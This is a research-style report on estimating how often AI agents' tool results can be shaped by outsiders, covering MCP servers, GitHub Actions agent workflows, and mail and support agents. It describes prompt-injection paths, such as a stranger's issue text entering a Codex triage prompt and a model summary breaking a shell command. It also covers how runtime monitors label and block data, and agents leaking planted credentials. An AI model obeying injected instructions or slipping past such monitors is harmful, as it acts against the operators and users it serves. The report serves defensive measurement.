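The analysis would still count too much, because MCP-BiFlow treats any source outside the program as external, whether it is a stranger's web page or a settings file that staff wrote. The study should record the type of source for each path, and experts should check a sample of tools, including some for which the analysis found no path. Suppose the analysis flags 40% of tools, and experts find that outsiders can influence 60% of the flagged tools they check and 5% of the others. The estimated tool rate is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 27%.

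A field rate would be harder to get because many servers probably return a service's whole reply as one piece of text. If a server did this with a list of GitHub issues, the analysis would mark the entire text, and an issue's title and its creation date would look equally open to outsiders. GitHub's rules determine who can set each field, and the server's code doesn't contain those rules.

### What the code leaves open

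Databases pose the same problem in a more serious form, because a database tool's code doesn't show who wrote the rows it returns. According to GitHub, CodeQL's default setting suits projects where tainted data can come only from remote network requests, and users can add files and databases as sources if they think these may contain tainted data. This option currently works only for Java, Kotlin and C#, but most MCP servers are written in other languages.

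Static analysis can sometimes follow data through storage. Dahse and Holz, in *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, describe an automated method for finding attacks in which a web application stores the attacker's text and the same application later uses it in a sensitive operation. In TrendAI's support-ticket demonstrations, by contrast, the support application wrote the row and a separate MCP server read it. An analyst would need the code of both programs and would have to know that they share a table, a fact that may be recorded only in the company's configuration.

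Outsiders can also influence a return value without any of their data flowing into it. If Solodit has no text for a report, search-solodit-mcp returns the fixed phrase "Report not found". The trace would not mark this phrase because it contains no outside data, but anyone who can publish or withdraw a report can determine whether the agent sees the phrase. Programmers call this an implicit flow. In *Do Android Taint Analysis Tools Keep Their Promises?*, Pauck, Bodden and Wehrheim (2018) tested six taint-tracking tools for Android apps. All six scored zero on implicit flows with default settings.

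Researchers can't read the source code of closed tools, or of many of the remote-only servers that make up nearly half the official MCP registry. They can test such servers from outside, as in *Exposed by Design* (2026), which assumes an attacker who sends requests to internet-facing servers without knowing their source code. But the replies don't reveal every place a server's data could come from.

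### The cost of knowing the right answer

Measuring how many paths an analyser misses requires knowing all the real paths in at least some programs. Establishing this ground truth takes a lot of work, as the Android study shows. Pauck and colleagues took 30 real apps and paired every source of private data with every sink through which it could leak, which gave 841,514 pairs. The six tools reported 1,007 of these pairs as leaks. The researchers read the code for the 26 that more than one tool had reported, confirming 22 and rejecting 4. That left 981 reported pairs unchecked, along with about 840,000 that no tool had reported. The researchers describe their ground truth as "most likely incomplete".

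Agreement between tools was a practical way to choose what to read, but it distorts the comparison. FlowDroid, the most widely used of the six, reported all 22 confirmed leaks and none of the 4 false ones. But the test excluded any leak that only one tool had found, so FlowDroid may have missed others. The tools also weren't independent, because four of them used the same list of sources and sinks and would all have missed any source that wasn't on it.

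Accuracy claims based on small test apps were also unreliable. Pauck and colleagues could reproduce only one of the published accuracy figures they checked, FlowDroid's score on a subset of one test suite. The suite's expected answers were sometimes wrong too. For one app, the suite listed one leak, although its own description of the app showed that there was none.

These tools are old and look for leaks of private data, so their error rates are weak evidence about MCP-BiFlow's. But ground truth is still scarce. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) compares FlowDroid with a language-model method on five real apps. Two annotators had to reverse-engineer the apps to check the reported flows. Each method found flows that the other missed, but the study couldn't calculate how many both had missed. In *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security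 analysers, 182 papers count the flaws a tool found as evidence that it works. Only 43 report precision and 39 report recall.

There is little labelled data for the languages of most MCP servers. *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (2025) found that the link to a JavaScript benchmark was dead, and it completed the only Python benchmark it found, which was unfinished. *PyFlow* (2026) tests Python analysers on small artificial programs with one source and one sink each. PyFlow itself did best, finding 103 of 120 vulnerable programs. It missed programs where data passed through library code or where the program built names at runtime. Real MCP servers rely heavily on libraries, so an analyser could easily miss more in them.

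Running the tools can confirm some paths. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) executes MCP tools in isolation and counts only the flows it observes as evidence of exposure. This avoids many false alarms but misses any path that the prepared inputs don't trigger, so running the tools can't find every real path either.

Ground truth for tool exposure should still take less work to establish than it did for Android leaks. The Android apps averaged about 28,000 source-sink pairs each, whereas the code behind one tool is usually short, and an expert only has to decide whether any outside source reaches the return value. At an assumed 15 minutes per tool, an expert could label 400 tools in 100 hours, but would have to leave many of the database tools marked as unknown.

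## AI agents in GitHub workflows: a deployment that can be inspected

Reading a tool's source code often doesn't reveal who wrote the data the tool returns. On GitHub this is easy to find out, because every issue, comment and proposed code change is labeled with its author's name. Some projects now run agents on this material, and anyone can inspect most of the setup if the project is public.

These agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that carries out automated jobs for a repository. The project's maintainers write a workflow, a file that lists the events that start a run (such as a new issue or a set time of day) and the steps to follow. If a step starts an agent, the file usually also contains the agent's prompt and permissions. In a public repository, anyone can read these files and often the logs of each run, which GitHub keeps for at most 90 days.

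The rules on who can write the content the agent reads are also public. Strangers can open issues and pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and according to *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), either can start a workflow. A researcher studying a company's mail assistant would need the company's help to learn any of this.

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) searched about 197,000 active repositories in October 2026 and found agent workflows in 4,598 of them (2.3%). Most of the 9,265 workflows appeared to be for reviewing changes (38%) or triage, such as sorting new issues (34%).

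### From a stranger's issue to the agent's action

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, describe a workflow that labels new issues in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue, which starts a run.
2. GitHub copies the issue's title and body into the prompt, next to the staff's instruction to choose labels.
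3. The workflow starts Codex. It could restrict who may do this, but its setting allows every user.
4. Codex replies with a list of labels.
5. A second job reads the list and attaches the labels to the issue.

If Codex treats part of the issue as an instruction, the stranger may influence how it uses its tools during the run. The stranger may also influence the list of labels, which the second job applies without human approval. OpenAI acknowledged the problem when Wang and colleagues reported it.

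In this example, GitHub put the stranger's text in the prompt before the agent made its first tool call, so a strict count of tool return values would leave it out. The text would count if the workflow passed only the issue's number and the agent fetched the issue with a tool. Wang and colleagues recommend this design because it keeps strangers' words out of the staff's instructions. But following their advice would raise a project's rate of influenceable tool values, even though strangers could write no more than before. A study of GitHub agents should therefore report separate rates for prompts and for tool return values.

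Some workflows probably combine the two. In a log from Microsoft's PowerToys project, an agent sorting issues starts by reading a file called issue-context.md. The name suggests that an earlier step had saved the issue there. If so, the stranger's text arrived through a tool that reads local files, and anyone classifying tools by name would have marked that tool as internal.

In GitHub Agentic Workflows (gh-aw), GitHub's framework for running agents in repositories, agents use tools to fetch content. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent reads issues and code through a read-only MCP server and can only propose changes. After the agent stops, other software checks the proposals, for example against a limit of three pull requests per run, and carries out those that pass.

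In one logged run, the gateway that filters content by its author's standing blocked an agent from reading the issue it was supposed to sort. The agent received only an error message and reported that it couldn't do the task. The issue's author influenced the tool's return value only by causing this error.

### What TaintAWI found in 13,392 workflows

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI to find workflows like OpenAI's. It applies static taint tracking to workflow files instead of to tool source code.

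They first studied actions, the reusable components that workflows are built from. GitHub's marketplace listed 1,027 actions as AI-assisted, and a search added 8 more. A language model classified the 1,033 that had usable metadata, and its answers matched those of human reviewers for 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 records. Only 160 of the actions run an agent. Another 572 use a language model, for example to summarise text, but show no clear signs of agentic tool use, and 301 don't use one. Workflows can pass a prompt to 453 of the actions, but only 21 have a setting for who may start them.

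TaintAWI's sources are the values that outsiders can supply, such as issue titles, comments and branch names. It follows them through variables, files and jobs, and looks for two patterns:

- **Prompt-to-agent:** an outsider's text enters the prompt of an agent that can act.
- **Prompt-to-script:** an outsider's text enters a model's prompt, and a later step uses the model's answer in a sensitive operation, such as editing an issue or running a command.

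A taint tracker can't follow data through a language model, so TaintAWI assumes that outside text in the prompt can influence the whole answer. One of GitHub's own workflow templates shows why this assumption is reasonable. In the template, a model summarised each new issue, and the next step pasted the summary into a shell command. A single quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early, and the shell would run the rest as a command. GitHub fixed the template in February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that TaintAWI flagged still used the old version.

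TaintAWI then removes the paths that an outsider can't trigger because of a check in the action or the workflow. Some actions don't run for users without write access, and some workflows add their own condition, such as a label that only staff can attach. An instruction telling the model to ignore injected text doesn't count as a check. Of 881 workflows with a path, 362 (41%) had an effective check. In 335 of them the check was part of the action, while only 56 had one added by the workflow's developer (29 had both).

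Wang and colleagues reviewed the remaining 519 workflows by hand and judged 496 to be exploitable, a precision of 95.6%. Of the 496, 103 had the prompt-to-agent pattern, 419 had the prompt-to-script pattern, and 26 of these had both.

TaintAWI's sensitivity is harder to establish because nobody has a complete list of vulnerable workflows. Wang and colleagues ran four other scanners and sampled, from each, 100 reports that TaintAWI hadn't made. Thirteen of the 400 were real flaws. The four scanners made about 5,800 such reports in total, including duplicates. If about 3% of these reports were real for each scanner, TaintAWI missed up to 190 flaws that the others found, plus an unknown number that no scanner found.

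The 13,392 workflows in the collection, from 10,792 repositories, allow us to compute several rates:

| Workflows | Number | Share of 13,392 |
|---|---|---|
| With a path from outside text to an agent's prompt or a sensitive operation | 881 | 6.6% |
| With such a path and no effective access check | 519 | 3.9% |
| Confirmed as exploitable by hand | 496 | 3.7% |
| Confirmed, with outside text in the prompt of an agent that can act | 103 | 0.8% |

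None of these is an exposure rate for tool return values. TaintAWI tracks text that the workflow inserts into a prompt, not what the agent fetches later, so it does not flag a workflow that passes only an issue number, even if the agent then fetches the issue.

Most of the confirmed cases don't involve an agent. In 393 of them, the workflow uses ai-inference, a GitHub action that sends text to a model and returns the answer. The action has no access check, and about half of the 795 workflows that use it were exploitable. Anthropic's claude-code-action, which can restrict users without write access, appears in 5,212 workflows but in only 13 confirmed cases.

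Many of the workflows may also not be in use. Of the 343 previously unreported flaws, 156 were in repositories with no stars and no successful workflow run on record. The collection also leaves out agents that a workflow starts from the command line or through gh-aw. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that these two methods accounted for over half of new agent workflows in the third quarter of 2026.

An access check only controls who can start a run, so it doesn't protect the agent from everything strangers write. If a maintainer replies to a stranger's bug report and asks the agent to fix the bug, the check lets the maintainer through and the agent reads the stranger's report. The same limit applies to the checks counted by Ogenrwot and colleagues, who found that 85% of workflows triggered by issues or comments restrict who can start them. The share was 55% among the 327 workflows triggered by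 pull_request_target, which can expose a repository's secrets to runs started by a stranger's pull request.

### What the GH-AWTrace logs contain

Workflow files describe what an agent may do, but only logs can show what its tools returned. Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GH-AWTrace*, collected logs from gh-aw on a large scale. They found 25,014 workflows in 5,051 repositories and downloaded whatever GitHub still had about their runs:

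| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Records of runs, August 2025 to September 2026 | 4,112,526 |
| Runs from the last 90 days, which could still have logs | 2,453,263 |
| Log archives downloaded | 1,633,215 |
| Archives that contained any files | 562,877 |

The non-empty archives come from 561,367 runs of 6,040 workflows, so they cover 14% of the runs and 24% of the workflows.

An agent's log can contain its visible messages, its tool calls and the responses to them, including refusals. One example shows an agent checking a software update by comparing two versions of a package, then posting a comment with its verdict. The logs in the published examples include the location and size of the prompt file but not the full prompt. Many calls and responses in these examples are also shortened, so anyone planning a study should first check how much of each result the original logs preserve.

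Khelifi and colleagues did not measure outside influence. Their only result across all the logs is that 31.7% of the archives come from runs GitHub recorded as failed, and they warn that the agent did not necessarily cause these failures.

The event that started a run is a poor indicator of exposure, because a scheduled agent that summarises the week's new issues reads strangers' text just as an agent started by a stranger's issue does. Schedules account for 45% of the non-empty archives, comments on issues for 10%, and changes to issues, such as opening one, for 5%.

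### A study that these logs would allow

Since GitHub records who wrote each item, researchers could use these logs to estimate an exposure rate for tool return values directly. The study would have five steps:

1. Draw workflows at random within each type of trigger, then draw a few runs from each workflow and keep those in which the agent called a tool.
2. Extract every tool call and its result, including shell commands and file reads.
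3. Identify the issues, comments and pull requests in each result, and look up their authors.
4. Look up each author's standing in the repository at the time of the run.
5. Classify each call, then calculate the share of calls and the share of runs with at least one result that an outsider wrote or could have changed.

Sampling workflows first, and then runs within each, matters because a few workflows produce a large share of the logs. The archives from 59 workflows triggered by pull_request_target make up 13% of the total, about 1,250 per workflow, compared with about 53 per scheduled workflow. Runs of the same workflow also tend to be alike because they share a prompt and a set of tools. If the correlation between them were 0.5, a sample of 6,000 runs would give as much information as about 1,090 unrelated runs if it took ten from each of 600 workflows, and as much as 2,000 if it took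 five from each of 1,200.

For step 4, researchers could use the categories from GitHub's filter. Owners, members and collaborators are insiders, and people with no history in the project are outsiders. Contributors are harder to place because the project has accepted their work before, but GitHub's default filter for public repositories still hides their issues and comments from agents. Researchers would do best to report one rate that counts contributors as outsiders and one that doesn't.

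Authors' names show which values outsiders wrote, but not every value outsiders can influence. For example, staff may have written every issue in a list, but a stranger could change the list by opening a new issue. The reverse can be true of merged code, because a stranger may have written a function but can no longer change it without another review. For every call, the study should record whether an outsider wrote the value and whether an outsider can influence it.

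Looking up authors would also miss text that one agent passes to another. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes three workflows in Microsoft's dotnet/runtime repository. One agent investigates failed tests and files issues about them, another reads those issues and tries to repair the code, and a third reviews their work and proposes changes to their instructions. An issue filed by the first agent would list an automated account as its author, even if it quoted an error message from a stranger's code. To trace such text, researchers would have to check what the first agent had read, which its log might show.

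GitHub's records don't cover every tool either. In a sample of 288 gh-aw workflow files, 60% had instructions involving GitHub's own interfaces, 58% had instructions involving local files or shell commands, and 14% had instructions involving retrieving information from the web. The researchers counted instructions rather than tool calls, but a study that only matched results to GitHub authors would still leave many unclassified.

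### How missing data would bias the result

The filter in gh-aw would probably cause the largest bias. GitHub introduced the filter's graded trust levels three months before the period the logs cover, so the study would measure what agents received after filtering, not what the tools would otherwise have returned. Both quantities are useful, but we can infer little from filtered results about agents without such a filter.

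Researchers may be able to recover the unfiltered rate from the gateway's log, which records the tool, the author and the author's standing for each item the gateway removes. The agent's own log is a poor substitute, because the gateway can shorten a list without notifying the agent. Khelifi and colleagues don't mention the gateway's log among the contents of their archives, so researchers might have to collect it themselves.

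A maintainer can already do a simpler version of this with GitHub's command-line tool, which can download only the runs in which the filter removed something. Dividing the number of these runs by the number in which the agent started gives the share of runs in which the agent requested content from people below the threshold. Without the filter, the session rate would be at least this high, because web pages and other sources could expose more runs.

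Another problem is that Khelifi and colleagues obtained no log archive for 821,672 of the runs from the last 90 days, a third of the total. Some of these runs may not have finished, and the logs of others may have been deleted or restricted. If maintainers tend to delete logs after an incident, the sample would underrepresent the runs that matter most.

The empty archives are less worrying. Of 2,900 checked, 2,699 listed only skipped jobs, which suggests that the agent never started, so those runs don't belong in the denominator.

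Looking up authors months later would introduce its own errors. Maintainers delete spam, so the items that researchers can no longer match to an author are more likely than average to come from outsiders. Researchers could calculate the rate twice, first counting all unmatched items as outsiders' and then counting none. An author's standing can also change, so a later lookup would classify an outsider's old comments as an insider's if that person has since become a collaborator.

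Measuring prompts separately would require reconstructing any that the logs don't contain. Researchers could do this by combining the workflow file with the text of the issue or comment that started the run. They would need the version of the file used in that run, which they can find through the commit identifier in the run's record.

Ogenrwot and colleagues found gh-aw in only 377 of the 4,598 GitHub repositories that currently have agent workflows, or 8%. A second source, the dataset in *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), covers 549,239 sessions of agents that developers started on GitHub's cloud platform. It includes prompts and 28.5 million tool calls, about 52 per session. If 2% of calls contained an attacker-influenced value and the calls were independent, 65% of sessions of that length would contain at least one.

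*AgentLogs* also has gaps. Nearly all of its sessions come from GitHub's Copilot. Session records often lack the text that triggered the session. That text may appear in the log, but it can be hard to extract reliably. The two datasets would still complement each other, since one covers recurring jobs under a filter and the other covers tasks developers assign.

### Email, office and customer-service agents

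The method should apply to other agents better than the rates would. GitHub Next says developers could extend its filter to another source, such as the ticket tracker Jira, by writing a new component that labels that source's data, and the rest of the system could stay the same. A measurement study would also have to label each source's data, and it would need the operator's permission to read the logs.

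Email is probably the easiest of these sources to label, because the domain of the sender's address usually shows whether that person works for the company. Forwarded messages cause the same problem as issues filed by an agent, since an employee's name appears above text that an outsider wrote. The rate could be much higher than on GitHub, because most mailboxes accept messages from anyone and have no equivalent of a maintainer who reviews a change before merging it.

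Attacker influence is harder to measure in shared documents, because the sharing settings show who can edit a document now but not who wrote each paragraph. A version history may help, but it would attribute pasted text to the employee who pasted it. An agent that only reads internal documents might have a far lower rate of attacker-influenced values than one that sorts public issues.

With customer-service agents, the rate depends on whom we regard as the user. If the agent assists the company's support staff, the customer is an outsider and nearly every session will contain an influenceable value, so the field rate is more useful to the operator than the session rate. If the customer talks to the agent directly, the customer is the user, and their own messages don't count as outside influence. The rate then depends on whether the agent's tools return anything that other customers could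 have changed, such as reviews or a shared record, and we can't determine how often that happens from GitHub's data.

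## Measuring a running agent with logs and planted markers

A company that runs its own mail or support agent has no equivalent of GitHub's public record of authors. But it can read its own settings, save what its tools return and send test data into its own systems, which outside researchers usually can't. It could measure its agent's exposure in six steps:

1. List every tool the agent can call and every field those tools return.
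2. For each field, record which application fills it and who can use that application.
3. Save a random sample of real sessions, with complete return values.
4. Label each returned field as influenceable, not influenceable or unknown.
5. Plant canaries (unique, harmless markers) where an outsider could write, and search the tools' return values for them.
6. Compute the exposure rates and correct them for labelling errors.

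Nobody appears to have published the results of all six steps for a production agent.

### Finding out who can write to each field

Suppose a shop's support staff use an agent that can search the mailbox, look up orders, fetch web pages, read server logs and pay refunds. Customers are outsiders here, because the staff are the agent's users. The first two steps give the shop a table, part of which might look like this:

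| Field | What fills it | Who can change it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email body | The mail server | Anyone with the address | Influenceable |
| Order: delivery note | The checkout form | Customers | Influenceable |
| Order: unit price | The price list | Staff | Not influenceable |
| Order: packing comment | The warehouse program | Warehouse staff | Not influenceable |
| Order: fraud score | An outside fraud-checking service | Not known | Unknown |

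A server's tool list may not include the fields each tool returns, so the shop should also collect field names from saved results. The shop will still miss fields that appear only in rare cases, such as the extra text a mail tool returns for a forwarded message. The table also goes out of date whenever someone connects a new tool.

The agent's developer may know the name of a database column but not which programs write to it, so the shop has to ask the people who run those programs. They can be wrong too, especially about old imports that nobody documented. The shop therefore needs a separate "unknown" label, because counting unknown fields as safe would lower the measured rate.

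### Saving and labelling real calls

The shop has to save each return value in full at the time of the call. The same query might return different data a week later, and a shortened copy may lack the part that an outsider wrote. If a filter sits between the tools and the model, the shop should save each value before and after filtering, to record both what the tools returned and what reached the model.

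Software can then apply most of the labels from the table, since a field such as the delivery note has the same label in every order. For the page fetcher and the log reader, the label depends on the call, so someone has to check which site or program the text came from. An expert should also check a random subset of all the labels to provide the error rates for step 6.

Text that one tool passes to another is harder to label, because ordinary logs list calls in order without recording which result fed which call. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs these links from such logs. The work was preliminary, and according to the paper, no benchmark with known answers exists for checking the quality of the links.

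Suppose the shop samples 2,000 calls. Of these, 900 return at least one influenceable field, 900 return only fields labelled safe, and 200 return unknown fields but no influenceable ones. If the labels are right, the call rate is between 45% and 55%.

### Planting markers as an outsider

The labels depend on what the staff believe about the shop's systems, and a canary test can check those beliefs. The tester opens an ordinary customer account and an email account with an outside provider. Neither account can have rights that a stranger couldn't get, because a message from a staff address, for example, might skip the spam filter and arrive where a stranger's wouldn't.

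The tester writes a different marker into each field that the accounts can reach, such as an email's subject, its body and an order's delivery note. Twelve random digits and lower-case letters are enough, because there are about 5 × 10^18 such strings and nobody else is likely to write the same one by accident. The tester keeps a private list of where and when they planted each marker. Markers shouldn't contain instructions or look like passwords, which security software might remove.

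The agent then does its ordinary work while a program searches for the markers in everything the agent's tools return. The search should include tools that are never supposed to return a customer's words, because a marker in their output reveals a path missing from the table. For instance, if the marker from the delivery note turns up in the packing comment, the warehouse program must be copying the note into the comment, and the shop has to change the comment's label.

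A hit proves that a path exists from that channel to that tool. Because the agent was doing ordinary work, the hit also shows that the agent uses this path in practice. Zhao and colleagues' canary tests used prompts that named the tool under test, so their hits show only that a path exists.

The share of calls that return a marker depends on how many markers the tester planted, so it doesn't measure the exposure rate. If one order in 500 contains a marker and the agent looks up orders at random, only 0.2% of lookups will return one, even though customers could have written a note on every order. The shop should use the calls that returned markers to correct its labels, then calculate the rate from the corrected labels.

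Suppose markers arrive in some of the unknown fields, showing that 120 of the 200 uncertain calls are influenceable. Another 60 calls, previously labelled safe, are found to contain a packing comment. The shop now has 1,080 influenceable calls and 80 uncertain ones, so the rate is between 54% and 58%. The upper limit rose because the old range allowed for unknown fields but not for wrong labels.

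### When no marker arrives

Failing to find a marker is much weaker evidence than finding one. If the tester plants markers in 60 separate emails and finds none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% (3 ÷ 60) on the chance that such an email reaches the agent during the test. If the search recognises only half of the markers that arrive, the limit rises to 10%. A single spam rule may also have stopped all 60 emails, in which case a different kind of email might still get through.

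This limit applies to emails like the tester's, not to the overall exposure rate. The agent may have ignored all 60 because they looked unimportant, but still read messages from other strangers all day.

A fault in the logging would also look like a miss. To rule this out, a staff member can plant one marker in a record that the agent is certain to read. If the search doesn't find that marker, the problem is in the logs or the search.

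Outside data can arrive without its marker. For example, a tool that returns only the first 500 characters of an email will cut off a marker at the end of a longer one. The tester can put a different marker after every 200 characters, and the last one to arrive will show roughly where the tool cuts the text.

Some data also takes a long time to arrive. A search engine has to index a new page before it can return it, and an agent may save a note today and read it next month. The search for markers should therefore continue after the tester stops planting them, and the shop should report how long the search lasted. If half the hits came in the final week of a four-week test, more will probably follow.

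Random strings are unlikely to appear in the output of a tool that summarises its source. An invented brand name or an unusual event, such as a heron damaging a parcel, is more likely to. A language model can look for the event in any wording, but it will make mistakes that an exact search wouldn't.

A number, a category or an on-off flag can't hold a marker, but the tester can check whether its value changes with their actions. Suppose they suspect that an order gets a fraud flag when its billing and delivery addresses differ. They place ten orders, tossing a coin before each one to decide whether the addresses will match. If the flag is unrelated to the addresses, the chance that it appears on exactly the orders with differing addresses is 1 in 2^10, or about 0.1%. For a count such as the length of the support queue, the tester can open extra tickets on randomly chosen days and compare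 the count on those days with the count on other days.

These tests can take up staff time with fake tickets and mislead customers with fake reviews. The shop should warn the staff affected, remove the test data afterwards and plant markers only in systems that it owns or has permission to test. That last restriction excludes much of the web, so tests of search tools will often be incomplete.

### What MCPHunt's canaries measured

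Researchers have also used canaries to track data leaving private sources. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that are not under attack copy passwords and access keys into places where they don't belong.

Researchers put fake credentials, called canaries, in files, database tables and other sources, then gave agents 147 tasks, such as moving a project to another folder or documenting the software it uses. The agents had eight MCP servers, including ones for files, databases, a browser and shell commands. A program searched the arguments of each tool call to see whether the agent had read a canary and later written it across a boundary, for example from one server to another. Five models each completed 723 runs, for a total of 3,615.

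In the main condition, GPT-5.4 spread a canary in 23.3% of 387 runs. The rate was 81% on tasks that required this by telling the agent to copy everything, and 13.5% on tasks the agent could have completed without the credentials, such as writing a summary or a script. Across the five models, the rate on tasks that didn't require the credentials ranged from 11.5% to 41.3%. In a separate set of runs with GPT-5.4, detailed instructions about what to leave out reduced this rate from 13.9% to 0.3%.

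The route mattered more than the model. GPT-5.4 spread canaries in 29 of 39 runs that moved data from a browser to a local file or database, but in none of 39 runs where it came across credentials during other work. Li and colleagues suggest that browser pages are harder to clean because they arrive as one block of text without separate columns. An average over all routes would therefore mostly reflect which tasks the researchers chose. A company that tests for incoming data should report each channel separately for the same reason.

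None of these figures is an exposure rate. In MCPHunt, a canary has to pass through the model before the search can find it, so the figures depend on what the model copies. An exposure test searches the tool's result before the model reads it. The model still affects which tools run, but it can't leave the marker out of the result. Li and colleagues also placed their canaries directly in the test environment, so their results don't show whether an outsider could have put anything there.

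Exact matching works equally well in both directions and needs no human judgement, but it misses data that has changed form. MCPHunt's search recognises a complete canary or a central part of at least ten characters. Li and colleagues had a language model review 150 of the 698 runs in which the search found nothing, and it flagged 12 (8%) for disclosing sensitive information. None of the 12 contained a complete canary. They caution that this 8% isn't an estimate of how many cases the search missed.

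As a control, Li and colleagues replaced the realistic credentials with obvious test values and recorded a rate of 0%. Their rules set that rate to zero whatever the search found, so it can't show that the search raises no false alarms. A company could check for false alarms by searching its logs from the month before it planted its markers, when any match would be an error. Li and colleagues also ran 108 tasks with two different sets of markers and got rates of 25.9% and 20.4%, a difference that chance could explain. Both sets used the same formats, so a company that wants to know whether format affects the result would need to try at least two formats.

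### How runtime monitors label data

A canary test covers only the paths where someone has planted a marker. Some security systems instead label all the data an agent handles as it runs, to block calls that outside data has influenced. These labels could also serve as measurements.

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, get many of their labels from the model itself. Their system adds fields to each tool, which the model must fill in with the source of every argument (the user's request, an earlier tool call or several sources at once) and whether it copied the value, derived it or made it up. The system removes these entries before the tool runs.

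The model can be wrong about where a value came from, or an attacker may have influenced its answer. Agent-Sentry therefore checks whether an argument's value also appears word for word in an earlier result from an untrusted tool. This catches cases where the model attributes an account number to the user when it came from an email. The check is less useful for common values. If "London" appears in both the user's request and a web page, we can't tell from the match which one the model used.

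PACT, a system by Fan and colleagues, relies less on the model's own account. It first checks whether a value exactly matches something the user wrote, then whether it exactly matches a field in an earlier tool result. If neither matches, it looks for a recognisable transformation of a known value. A language model judges some of the remaining cases, but PACT treats an unclear value as untrusted if it would determine something sensitive, such as a recipient.

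When the agent combines values, PACT keeps all their origins and their lowest trust level. A summary that combines a web page and a staff document therefore has both as origins but only the web page's trust level. In a controlled test, discarding the origins from earlier steps lowered the share of attacks blocked from 100% to 80%, because an outsider's text could pass through a second tool and lose its label. But keeping every origin tends to increase the share of marked values as a session gets longer, even if the outsider's contribution to each value becomes very small.

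*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor that can give each field in a tool's result its own trust level. In one example, a contact's name is trusted but their email address is not, because the address came from outside. Whoever installs the monitor has to set these levels. Any field without its own level gets the level of the whole result, so if none are set, the monitor is no more precise than one that labels whole results.

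None of these three papers appears to report what share of calls or arguments had untrusted origins. Agent-Sentry does calculate such a share for each call, as one of the inputs to its decision:

untrusted share = arguments with at least one untrusted source ÷ arguments with a stated source.

An operator could average this over all its calls, but the average would measure how the agent used outside data, not how much it received. An agent that read a hundred emails and took no action would add nothing to the average.

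The share of untrusted arguments would also depend on how users word their requests. In the existing benchmarks that Sequeira and colleagues used, a typical request tells the agent to read a file and pay the bill described there, so the account number comes from the file. In their own benchmark, more requests include the account number or a similar detail. A version of Agent-Sentry trained on their benchmark allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs there, but only 64.4% on the existing benchmarks. Sequeira and colleagues attribute the drop partly to this difference in wording. A share measured on either benchmark would be a poor estimate for a real agent whose users write differently.

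All three systems also depend on labels that people assigned to the sources. Agent-Sentry's example of an email assistant labels the tool that reads contacts as trusted and the tool that reads emails as untrusted. Chinaei's example marks part of a contact as untrusted. Either choice could be right, depending on the address book. PACT's default rules give web pages, emails, retrieved files and outside services the lowest trust, and rank structured results from internal tools higher. These rules would probably treat a support database as internal, even though customers wrote the tickets in it. Such labels save the operator work in step 4, but the operator still needs the table of who can write to each field.

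### How much coarse labels mark and block

What a monitor attaches its labels to affects both the rate it measures and how much legitimate work it blocks. Suppose an agent sends 100 emails, one per session, each with a recipient, a subject and a body. In 95 sessions, it reads a stranger's web page before sending the email. The page influences the body of 80 emails, and in 2 of those it also determines the recipient.

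| What the monitor marks | Measured rate | Emails stopped if it blocks everything marked |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent read the page | 95 of 100 (95%) | 95 |
| Calls with any argument from the page | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 |
| Arguments from the page | 82 of 300 (27%) | 80 |
| Recipients from the page | 2 of 100 (2%) | 2 |

Marking arguments individually reduces the measured rate from 80% to 27%, but it doesn't let any more emails through if the monitor still blocks every call that has a marked argument. The monitor also needs a rule for which arguments may come from outside. PACT gives each argument a role and accepts outside data as content, but not as a destination or a command.

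Fan and colleagues tested the effect of these distinctions on constructed cases with correct origin labels. All versions of the monitor blocked every attack, but the amount of legitimate work they allowed varied widely:

| What the monitor checks | Legitimate tasks allowed |
|---|---|
| The whole call, and every argument must come from the system itself | 8.3% |
| The whole call, with one required trust level for each kind of tool | 58.3% |
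| Each argument, according to its role | 100% |

The first version is an extreme case because it rejects even a recipient that the user typed. The percentages also appear to come from 12 tasks (1, 7 and 12 of them), so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

The gain was smaller when PACT had to infer the labels itself. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, the agent completed about 58 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks without a monitor, 45 with PACT and 30 with CaMeL, which Fan and colleagues classify as a defense that works on whole calls. Both defenses stopped all 27 attacks, but the agent had resisted 24 of them without a monitor. PACT therefore stopped three more attacks, while the agent completed about 13 fewer ordinary tasks. PACT's benefit could be larger against stronger attacks.

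Fan and colleagues also ran PACT for seven days on 280 calls to 15 tools. It blocked 13 calls, all of them attacks, and allowed the other 267. Setting up the rules took 75 minutes. The blocked calls (4.6%) include only cases where PACT found a forbidden origin, so 4.6% is not a rate of attacker influence. The allowed calls could have contained any amount of outside text in arguments where PACT permits it. Fan and colleagues don't describe who carried out the attacks, and they warn against treating the run as a comprehensive field trial.

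### Publishing rates without publishing logs

Model developers receive tool results from many agents, because each result goes to the model as text. None appears to have published how many of these results an outsider could have influenced. They would have trouble working this out alone, because although they can recognise an email or a web page, a database row may look the same whether staff or the public filled it in. An agent's operator can find out who filled it in, but sees only its own agents. A broad measurement would therefore need the developers' large volume of data and the operators' labels showing who supplied each value.

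Other statistics from developers would measure different things. A count of the tool results that a developer's detector flagged as prompt injection would include false alarms and leave out harmless text from strangers. Figures on how long agents work without human approval would show how closely people supervise them, but not how often they read outside data.

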